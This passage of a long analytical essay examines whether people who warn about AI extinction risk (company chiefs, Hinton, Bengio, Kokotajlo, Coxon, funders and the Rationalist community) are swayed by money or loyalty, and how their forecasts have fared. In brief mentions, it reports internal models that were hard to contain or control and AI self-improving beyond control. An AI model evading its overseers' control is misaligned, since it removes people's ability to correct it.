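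An example with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Amodei believes his warnings and that he does not. Suppose also that he would call for a joint slowdown with probability 0.8 if he believed them and 0.5 if he did not. The September essay would then raise the listener's estimate that he is sincere from 50 to 62 per cent. If instead he would order a delay on his own with probability 0.3 if sincere and 0.05 if not, the delay alone would raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent. The 0.05 may be too low, because even an insincere chief executive would want to protect the company's valuable model weights from theft. With a probability of 0.15, the estimate would rise only to 67 per cent.

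There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the new investors had already paid. Outsiders cannot easily check how much work the company gave up, since it is continuing research on a smaller scale. But Amodei now has shareholders who can sell and rivals who can use the six weeks to catch up, so the delay probably did the company some harm.

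The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. On that estimate, the world gains one day for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic gives up. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary delays, but it does not make Anthropic's delay insincere, because a company can make a real sacrifice that does little for everyone else.

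What employees say to each other should also help, because it isn't meant to win customers. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

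A company cannot charge customers for a model it is afraid to release, so these fears go against the financial interests of employees who own shares. The report's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have something extraordinary in reserve is also good publicity. But if either company had planted the report as an advertisement, the part about models being hard to control would have been damaging to include. Neither company embraced the story. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report strengthens the case that concern inside the companies is real, though people who have worked together for years may also have frightened one another.

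### Alexander and his critics

In October, Alexander gave three arguments against the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot. The first is that outside experts are just as worried as company staff. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of the researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but they may still have spread it through industrial selection, by giving a platform to honest people whose views suit them.

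His second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. The 62-page transcript of Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky and others predates the 2016 safety paper that Amodei cites as his early work on the subject, so he did not make up his belief to help sell shares in 2026. Altman's record is weaker support because he wrote his February 2015 warning less than a year before he helped found OpenAI, which used the danger of AI as a reason for people to join and fund it. His tone has also changed with his circumstances, as the table shows. Even leaders who were sincere from the start can hold on to a belief partly because it has become useful to them.

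The third argument is that the supposed plots would be very foolish, and it has considerable merit. A company that says its product might kill everyone alarms officials and customers, and gives lawyers a statement to use against it in court if anything goes wrong. If it predicts the end of the world in order to win mild regulation, it could easily end up with severe regulation.

*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) gives the best reason to think such a plan might not be dumb. Stoller doubts that the AI companies have a sustainable business, since they compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese open models. Such a business might welcome rules that slowed its rivals, even if they slowed it too. The essay looked well timed, since Stoller first published it the day before Amodei's call to slow down. But he assumed that the companies were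 probably losing money, whereas Karpf reports two profitable quarters for Anthropic. A profitable leader has less reason to want the AI race stopped than a company going broke, though it may still want rules that preserve its lead.

The weakest part of Stoller's argument is his claim that executives "engineered" the panic. Jacob Coxon set it off when he left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, then said that Coxon was right about what employees believed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent or more. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it is unlikely to have arranged for a departing researcher to say such things about it.

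Lennard avoids this problem by conceding the point about sincerity. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. Alexander's first two arguments don't answer this claim, because it doesn't require executives to be plotting or lying. AlgorithmWatch is also less conspiratorial than its comparison with tobacco suggests. It raises the possibility of a secret meeting but thinks executives more likely just saw how well the story worked. However, the experiments and the history of the AI Act count against Lennard on whether such talk actually reduces attention to present harms.

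### Sincere warnings that are also useful

Much of this argument goes wrong because people treat a warning's usefulness to a company as evidence that it is insincere. If a leader became worried for reasons unrelated to his company's interests, and his warning later helped the company, his belief is still as good evidence of danger as when he formed it. The evidence since 2013 suggests this is roughly what happened with Amodei, but it is less clear for Altman.

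Company leaders can give sincere warnings and still mislead people by leaving out other concerns. Suppose a company's staff worry about extinction, job losses and the copyright in their training data, but its executives give speeches only about extinction. The executives may believe everything they say. Listeners should take the worry about extinction seriously, but should not conclude from the executives' silence on copyright that the company sees no problem with it.

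A leader who sincerely believes in the danger can also propose a remedy that serves his own interests. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, fears that the solution will position both companies to maximize profit. A reader can share either suspicion without doubting the danger, and can read a proposal to see whom it would restrict.

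Karpf did this with Amodei's September essay, which compared the monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to regulators' oversight of banks. Karpf objected that bank regulators matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Requiring these evaluators by law would answer part of Karpf's objection, if the law also specified what happens to a company when they find something wrong.

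## Do warners outside the companies have interests too?

Alexander's first argument against the idea of a corporate plot relies on people who do not run AI companies, including Hinton, Bengio, and former employees such as Kokotajlo and Coxon. If they have nothing to gain, the fear they share with Amodei is much harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. But academics can own shares and non-profits need donors, so it matters what each of these people stood to gain or lose.

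### What Hinton gave up and what he kept

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there. According to DW, he said he left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had "acted very responsibly".

Geoffrey Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than a younger researcher would have. He was 75, and in 2013 Google had paid $44 million for the small company he had founded with two of his students. His resignation is good evidence that he wanted to speak freely, but it was not a large financial sacrifice. It may have been a greater sacrifice of pride. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work, and loyalty to that work would have inclined him to reassure people. A cynic could answer that warning of human extinction also flatters him, because it makes the technology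 he helped create seem more important.

Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google in May 2023, and he still had ties to Cohere, a smaller company that sells language models to businesses. Two of its three founders had worked with him at Google. He also invested in its 2021 funding round, according to the University of Toronto's *AI startup Cohere raises US$40-million for natural language software*. Cohere still named him as a backer in June 2023, when it announced that it had raised another $270 million. The size of his stake is not public, and it is unclear whether he still has it.

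The stake seems unlikely to explain his warnings. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and LeCun and Ng expected licensing to hurt companies like it. Cohere might gain a little if talk of extinction made all language models sound powerful, but an investor who wanted that could have praised the models without calling for restrictions on them.

In June 2024 Hinton also became an adviser to CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to design materials, including some for capturing carbon dioxide. Hogg (2024) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' quit Google a year ago* that LeCun welcomed the company too and said Meta planned to work with it. An interest in CuspAI evidently does not commit anyone to a particular view on extinction risk.

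Hinton's connections to Google are more reason to discount his praise of the company than his warning about AI. In *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*, Google announced a gift of 10 million Canadian dollars for a university chair in his name. The money does not go to him, but the chair is a considerable honour from a former employer. When he left, he said Google had acted responsibly, and when he later accused people in big companies of playing down the risk, he made an exception for Hassabis. He may be right about both Google and Hassabis.

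### Bengio's non-profit

Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025. It aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Eric Schmidt's foundation Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

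LawZero, which Bengio founded, would have little reason to exist if ordinary AI agents turned out to be safe. LeCun is in a similar position, because his company AMI depends on language models being a dead end. Each man held his view before founding his organisation, so the organisation cannot have produced it, but each would now find it harder to change his mind.

However, AMI's first funding round was about 34 times as large as LawZero's starting budget. AMI also has shareholders who can grow rich if its founder is right, while LawZero is a non-profit and has no shareholders. Bengio could probably have earned far more by joining a company, at a time when Meta was reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million. LawZero gives him a laboratory and the chance to pursue his own idea, which many scientists would value more than money.

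### Kokotajlo's two million dollars

Employees who resign can lose shares as well as a salary. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement promise, he risked $2 million in shares he had already earned, which he said made up roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

In the end Kokotajlo seems to have kept his vested equity, the shares he had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the exit terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. The company also released most former staff from their promises. So it is wrong to say that Kokotajlo gave up $2 million, although he did give up his salary and any shares he would have earned by staying.

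His refusal is still a costly signal, because its value as evidence depends on what he expected at the time. If he thought there was an even chance of losing the shares, he accepted an expected loss of $1 million to be free to criticise his former employer. Because OpenAI later changed its policy, he may still have a financial stake in the company, whose valuation has risen several-fold since 2024. He also runs the AI Futures Project, which depends on donations and would attract fewer of them if people stopped worrying about AI.

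### Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post on X that had more than 115 million views by the next day. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) mocked him as a 27-year-old who had worked there for "all of four months". But Alexander wrote that Coxon had likely given up millions of dollars in equity.

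Both accounts are incomplete. Coxon had spent a total of three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, so he was not a newcomer. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested. He left two months before reaching that point, so he received no shares.

Neither Coxon nor Axios put a value on the shares. If Coxon had a $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years, as grants at technology companies often do, two more months would have brought him the first eighth, or $500,000. The remaining $3.5 million would have been pay for work he had not yet done. On those figures, Alexander is right that Coxon gave up millions only if we count the years he might have stayed. The $500,000 better measures what his timing cost him, because he could have had it for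 just two more months of work.

If he had stayed two more months, he would also have been at Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. The company was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion when he left, according to The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owns shares in Anthropic's main competitor.

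His OpenAI shares do not seem to explain his criticism of Anthropic. He did complain of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" among his colleagues. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he were trying to damage the company. His post accused both companies of moving too fast. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that at Stanford in November he called for a rule limiting training to 5 per cent of AI computing power, which would restrict OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

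Coxon judges other people's financial interests more harshly than his own. At the same event he dismissed Huang and Sacks, who both oppose tight regulation, as people who "only say things that benefit their stock price". He also said that the frontier companies talk about slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving. By the same standard, a listener should consider his OpenAI shares before accepting what he says. Those shares make him slightly more credible, unless a slowdown would make OpenAI more profitable.

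### Who pays for AI safety?

Most AI safety organisations outside the companies depend on grants. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation funds technical research, policy work and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field, so its staff can influence many careers.

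Several of the main donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky took a job there in 2025.

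Non-profits can have other ties to companies. The Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause, and WHDH, a Boston television station, described the institute as backed by Elon Musk. Musk, who signed the letter, started his own AI company, xAI, the same year, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. This is a reason to be suspicious of his signature, but a much weaker reason to suspect the more than 30,000 other people who eventually signed.

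A donor with Anthropic shares who funds warnings about AI may be helping to advertise Anthropic's caution. But he may have bought the shares because he was already worried about AI and wanted a careful company to succeed. The grantees' interest is clearer when they compare companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and a non-profit that hopes for some of the money has good reason to criticize Anthropic less while still warning about AI in general. Its general warning may therefore be more trustworthy than its opinion of which company is safest.

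The more common accusation is that funders reward alarm, which is roughly what Sacks meant by "propaganda money". As with industrial selection, this could happen without anybody lying. Suppose a foundation supports 50 researchers who find a serious danger and 50 who find little, and each round it renews 90 per cent of the first group's grants and 60 per cent of the second's. After three rounds, about 36 of the first group and 11 of the second are left, so 77 per cent of those still funded are alarmed, though none has changed their mind. The foundation's staff might think they were just backing the more promising work.

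A grant ties someone to a conclusion more strongly when they have few other job options. A machine-learning researcher who decided that the danger was small could move to a company and probably earn several times as much. A campaigner whose whole career has been in AI safety might struggle to find comparable work. Campaigners therefore probably face more financial pressure to stay worried than researchers do, although the researchers usually know more about the systems.

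Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it held an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes for work that might change its views on AI. It awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to three economists who argued that interest rates gave no sign that markets expected transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay against a popular argument that AI systems would suddenly stop sharing human goals as they became more capable. A runner-up put the chance that AI would learn by default to deceive its trainers at under 1 per cent. A foundation that wanted only warnings about AI would not have chosen these winners. But a one-time prize does not show that the foundation would support someone's career if they kept arguing that the risk is low.

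### Books, newsletters and followings

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more visible incentive, the sales of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Royalties on a $30 hardback are typically $3 to $4.50 a copy, so 100,000 sales would earn the two men $300,000 to $450,000 between them, before their agent's cut. That is a useful sum, but Yudkowsky had been warning about superhuman AI for about two decades before the book came out, and for much of that time hardly anybody would have paid to read about it. Their jobs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded and that relies on donors who share its fears, probably matter more to them than the royalties.

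Campaigners can also sound alarmed because they think alarm will help. Coxon told Grayson that people needed to "start publicly freaking out more", so that public pressure would force governments to act. Someone who believes this has a reason to choose frightening words, even when calmer ones would describe his opinion better. A listener could reasonably take Coxon's tone less seriously while accepting his account of what his colleagues at Anthropic believed.

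Critics of extinction talk have much the same incentives. Emily Bender published *The AI Con* in 2025 with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and its title is at least as hard to back away from as Yudkowsky's. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Those foundations care about discrimination and inequality, and they could favour researchers who find them, just as Open Philanthropy could favour researchers who find a risk of extinction. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor also have books and newsletters.

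Bode begins his attack on Coxon by asking readers to consider a paid subscription. People who subscribe to a newsletter that ridicules AI doom presumably want more ridicule, and Bode would disappoint them by deciding that Coxon had a point. But the request is a poor reason to dismiss him. A better one is that he describes Coxon as fearing that software will gain human-level awareness, whereas the danger Coxon described at Stanford was AI systems improving themselves faster than anybody can control, which would not require consciousness. Bode's concessions deserve more attention than his jokes because they go against the theme of his article. He accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop bioweapons or shut down a power grid, and he thinks people who are frightened by automated hacking are mostly sincere.

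### One community

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) gives a reason to discount warners that does not depend on money. He grants that Coxon and his colleagues mean what they say, but argues that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and online forums and aims to teach clearer thinking. Its members' careers, fortunes and romances are all tied to it, he writes, and they have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. He sees them as ideologues whose sincerity gives outsiders little reason to believe them.

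Karpf's point about independence is serious, and some of Alexander's own evidence supports it. To show that Amodei was worried before he had a company, Alexander cites a 2013 transcript of Amodei discussing strategy with Yudkowsky. The transcript is evidence against a commercial motive, but it also places Amodei in the community Karpf describes. Christiano, whom Alexander lists among the people who left companies, worked with Amodei on OpenAI's first safety team and was Karnofsky's housemate. Alexander is one of the best-known Rationalist writers, and he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. These people may all be right, but they did not reach their opinions independently.

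But people may join such a community because its arguments persuade them. If so, they held the belief before they formed the friendships, so the friendships do not explain it. Epidemiologists also tend to know and marry one another, and few people discount their warnings about a virus for that reason.

This reply answers the charge that the community produced the belief, but it does not make the members' agreement evidence for that belief. Suppose 1,000 capable researchers read the arguments for extinction risk. A hundred are persuaded and join the community, while the other 900 go back to their work and say nothing. A journalist who visits the community will find that all its members agree, and would have found the same if the arguments had persuaded 600 people. The members' unanimity therefore shows nothing about how good the arguments are. It would be more useful to know what share of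 the people who heard the arguments were convinced, and whether those best able to judge were convinced more often.

Surveys of AI researchers come closer to measuring this, because they reach many people with no ties to the Rationalists. The median estimate in Grace and colleagues' survey was 5 per cent, far below that of Kokotajlo, who according to Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. But 5 per cent is still a serious risk, and Rationalist influence is an implausible explanation for the answers of thousands of researchers around the world.

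Hinton and Bengio are also difficult for Karpf to explain. Both had spent decades in academic research and were famous before they started warning about AI. Neither needed the Rationalists for work or friendship. Bengio's donors now include several people close to that community, but he changed his mind about the risks before they funded LawZero. The community may still have influenced both men indirectly, since its members had spent years developing the arguments that later reached a wider audience.

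Karpf is less convincing about what the community's members want. He thinks they consider themselves more gifted than everyone else and so want the industry to regulate itself, or at most want governments to enforce agreements its leaders have reached. But Coxon, whose resignation prompted the article, wants governments to impose a slowdown and an international body to monitor chips. Coxon did fit Karpf's description in one exchange at Stanford, answering "Yeah, ideally" when the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve the problem.

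A community can also be hard to leave. A Rationalist who came to think that the danger was tiny might lose friends and a job. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic does not test this, because he gave up shares but probably gained standing among people who fear AI. He has shown some willingness to embarrass them, though. He told his Stanford audience that people in AI safety had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic would be good for the world. We have only his account, and the people he described may not have supported the idea, but someone anxious to protect the community would not have brought it up in front of 200 people.

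### Compared with company equity

At a valuation of $2 trillion, a founder's 1 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth $20 billion, while LawZero's starting budget would buy 0.0015 per cent of the company. The table compares such a founder with the warners discussed above.

| Speaker | Gave up or risked | Has or could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A Google salary, at 75 | A stake in Cohere as of 2023, size unknown; advises CuspAI |
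| Bengio | Probably much higher pay at a company | Leads a non-profit that started with $30 million |
| Kokotajlo | Risked $2 million in shares, which he apparently kept | Leads a non-profit that depends on donations |
| Coxon | All his Anthropic shares, two months before any vested | OpenAI shares, value unknown |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nothing comparable | Royalties and jobs that depend on donations |
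| Founder with 1 per cent of Anthropic | Depends on how much the founder gives away | $20 billion |

People who warn about AI from outside the companies have far less money at stake than company founders, but their bias isn't necessarily smaller in proportion. A founder worth $20 billion could lose half of it and live the same way, while a policy analyst who lost a $100,000 grant might be unable to pay rent. The analyst may therefore feel more pressure to say what the funder wants to hear than the founder feels to say what helps the company.

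Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Two months later, Grayson still introduced him simply as a former researcher. Even if Karpf had been right, a non-profit salary would probably be less than Coxon could have earned at Anthropic, so the prospect of one doesn't explain well why he left. If he became less sure of the danger some years from now and did not say so, such a salary would better explain his silence.

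## Have people with a stake in AI been worse forecasters?

If money and loyalty bias what people say about AI, listeners who adjust for that bias should have more accurate beliefs. Nobody can test this yet on extinction, but many forecasts of AI's abilities and of the companies' revenue can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Its results count against ignoring company leaders because of their interests.

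### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that the general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political events, made the largest errors, underestimating AI progress. These groups also had the least at stake. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that a good rule of thumb would have been to expect whatever they predicted for six months' time to happen in six to 18 months.

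Many of the forecasts come from a panel of 339 specialists in industry, universities and policy, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results. The table compares some of the panel's and Todd's forecasts with the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days, and annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

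| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Median expert 75%, median member of the public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
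| Share of work done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The panel was still underestimating AI progress in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

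Todd's own revenue forecast may err in the other direction. He thinks his median for the frontier companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too optimistic, but he expects the outcome to fall within the range he gave.

Todd's scoring is least rigorous for company leaders, who did not answer the panel's questions, so he had to judge them by their public remarks. He also had a reason to like the result, because readers had accused him of repeating chief executives' hype in his March 2025 article on human-level AI. But he reports his own forecasting errors, and the experts' errors on FrontierMath don't depend on his judgement.

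People outside the companies who warn about AI have a similar record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their forecasts were not consistently too high, as we would expect if such people habitually exaggerated what AI can do. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They guessed too high on one programming test (88 per cent against an actual 81) and too low on a test of hacking skills (62 against 82). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

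### What a listener who ignored Hassabis would have believed

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and that people would see the result within a year or a year and a half. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed its panel that August and September, and the experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. One panel member with a low forecast discounted "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

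On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal systems that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but somewhat controversial.

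A listener who ignored Hassabis and adopted the experts' forecast would have expected a 50% chance of a solution by about mid-2038, assuming the chance rises steadily between 2030 and 2040. That is nearly 12 years too late. A listener who believed him would have expected a solution by July 2026 and been wrong by two months. Averaging the two dates would have given mid-2032, almost six years too late.

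This comparison makes Hassabis look better than he should, because a competitor's system solved the problem and his own team had not. It is also a little unfair to the panel, because some members gave low figures on account of a prize rule unrelated to AI's abilities, which requires at least two years between publication and award. But Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

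On other questions, ignoring the companies did less harm to a listener's forecasts. A listener who shared the superforecasters' view of revenue would have been five months late or a little more. On FrontierMath, someone who thought Todd's 32 per cent was too high would have been wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Nearly all the forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and a listener who took the boldest talk of disruption literally would have done worse than one who ignored it.

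### Eight predictions by name

The table lists one successful and one failed forecast for each of two company leaders and two prominent skeptics. Because everyone has one of each, it can't show who is the best forecaster.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | AI able to "prove unsolved mathematical theorems", and much else, could come "as early as 2026" | Right about theorems; the rest is in dispute |
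| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months" | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Missed |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; language models could answer such questions by 2023 |
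| LeCun, March 2024 | "No", in reply to Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses | Largely right |
| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt | Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics was "pure fantasy" | Wrong |

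Altman and Marcus made nearly opposite predictions about AI agents in the same month, and Marcus's was more accurate. On mathematics, Marcus was less accurate than Schmidt, who had invested in Anthropic. A listener who always sided with whoever had less money in AI would have been right about agents but badly wrong about mathematics.

Amodei's forecast about code shows how inside knowledge can mislead. A member of the expert panel called the forecast "a fantastic dud", but Amodei said in October 2025 that it had already come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He seems to have assumed that other programmers would change as fast as those at a company that builds coding tools.

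AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the optimists more harshly than Todd does. By early September the site had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses: Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents, Musk's on superhuman intelligence, and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The results differ partly because the site counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd counts it as a modest error. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what company leaders say.

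### Bias and inside knowledge

A biased forecaster can be more accurate than an unbiased one who knows less. Suppose an insider's predicted dates are on average six months too early and typically scatter by four months around that average, while an outsider's are right on average but scatter by 24 months. The insider's typical error is the square root of 6² + 4², or about seven months, which is less than a third of the outsider's 24. A listener who knew about the bias could add six months to each of the insider's dates and reduce the typical error to four months.

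These figures are invented, but Todd recommends a correction of this kind, allowing six to 18 months for what company leaders expect in six. That keeps the information in their forecasts. The real outsiders were worse than the one in the example, because nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

Company leaders see results months before the public does, which probably explains some of their accuracy but can't explain all of it. OpenAI set its new model to work on the Millennium problems only a week before it published the proof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." It is also unclear whether ordinary employees forecast differently from everyone else. Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the panel's industry members and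 its academics, economists and policy specialists, but only about a quarter of the industry members worked for a leading AI company.

Outsiders who try to allow for a company's interests can also misjudge those interests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why forecasters underestimated AI's progress in hacking. Many forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since these would invite scrutiny, but the companies did report them.

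### Right for the wrong reason

A company leader who predicts rapid progress regardless of the evidence will look like an excellent forecaster whenever progress is rapid. Listeners learn nothing from his prediction, and they can't use 18 months of fast progress to distinguish him from a leader who made the same prediction after studying the evidence.

The leaders' correct forecasts amount to far fewer independent successes than a simple count would give, because scores in mathematics, scores in programming and the length of tasks that AI can complete all depend on the same models. Todd says that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so anyone who had predicted this, for whatever reason, was right about many questions at once.

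In green technology, the people closest to the field were too hopeful about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The experts did better on four questions about AI, giving what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent. But they did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters.

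The tournament doesn't show that money caused either error, since experts may simply be enthusiastic about their subject. But someone who concluded from the AI results that people close to a technology should be trusted would have been misled about hydrogen. A member of the expert panel made a similar point about driverless cars, calling the technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising".

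### From capabilities to catastrophe

The deadlines for the most important predictions have not passed. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Applying Todd's correction would triple the wait of about three years until the end of 2027, moving the latest date to the end of 2033, though this stretches the correction far beyond the short forecasts it came from. The expert panel's median date for a roughly comparable milestone is 2050, if it happens this century, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Biased stock analysts were also least reliable about the distant future, so the leaders' near-term record only weakly supports their longer forecasts.

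The forecasts that can be checked so far mostly concern how capable AI would become, and none of these milestones is a catastrophe. Warnings of catastrophe also depend on AI escaping human control or falling into the wrong hands. The results weaken the case of skeptics who rely on the limits of language models, as LeCun partly does, but not Huang's claim that engineers can make capable systems safe.

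One question that has been resolved concerns the danger more directly. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, which even this worried group had thought unlikely. But the rating measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon, not whether anyone has used it to do so, and OpenAI assigns the rating itself.

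The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and more will come due in 2030.

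## How should scientific assessments treat contributors' interests?

Governments cannot yet use past forecasts to judge whom to believe about catastrophe, so many have turned to panels of experts who assess the evidence together. Some of the people best qualified for these panels work for companies that build advanced AI, or for organisations founded because of its dangers. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, accusations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

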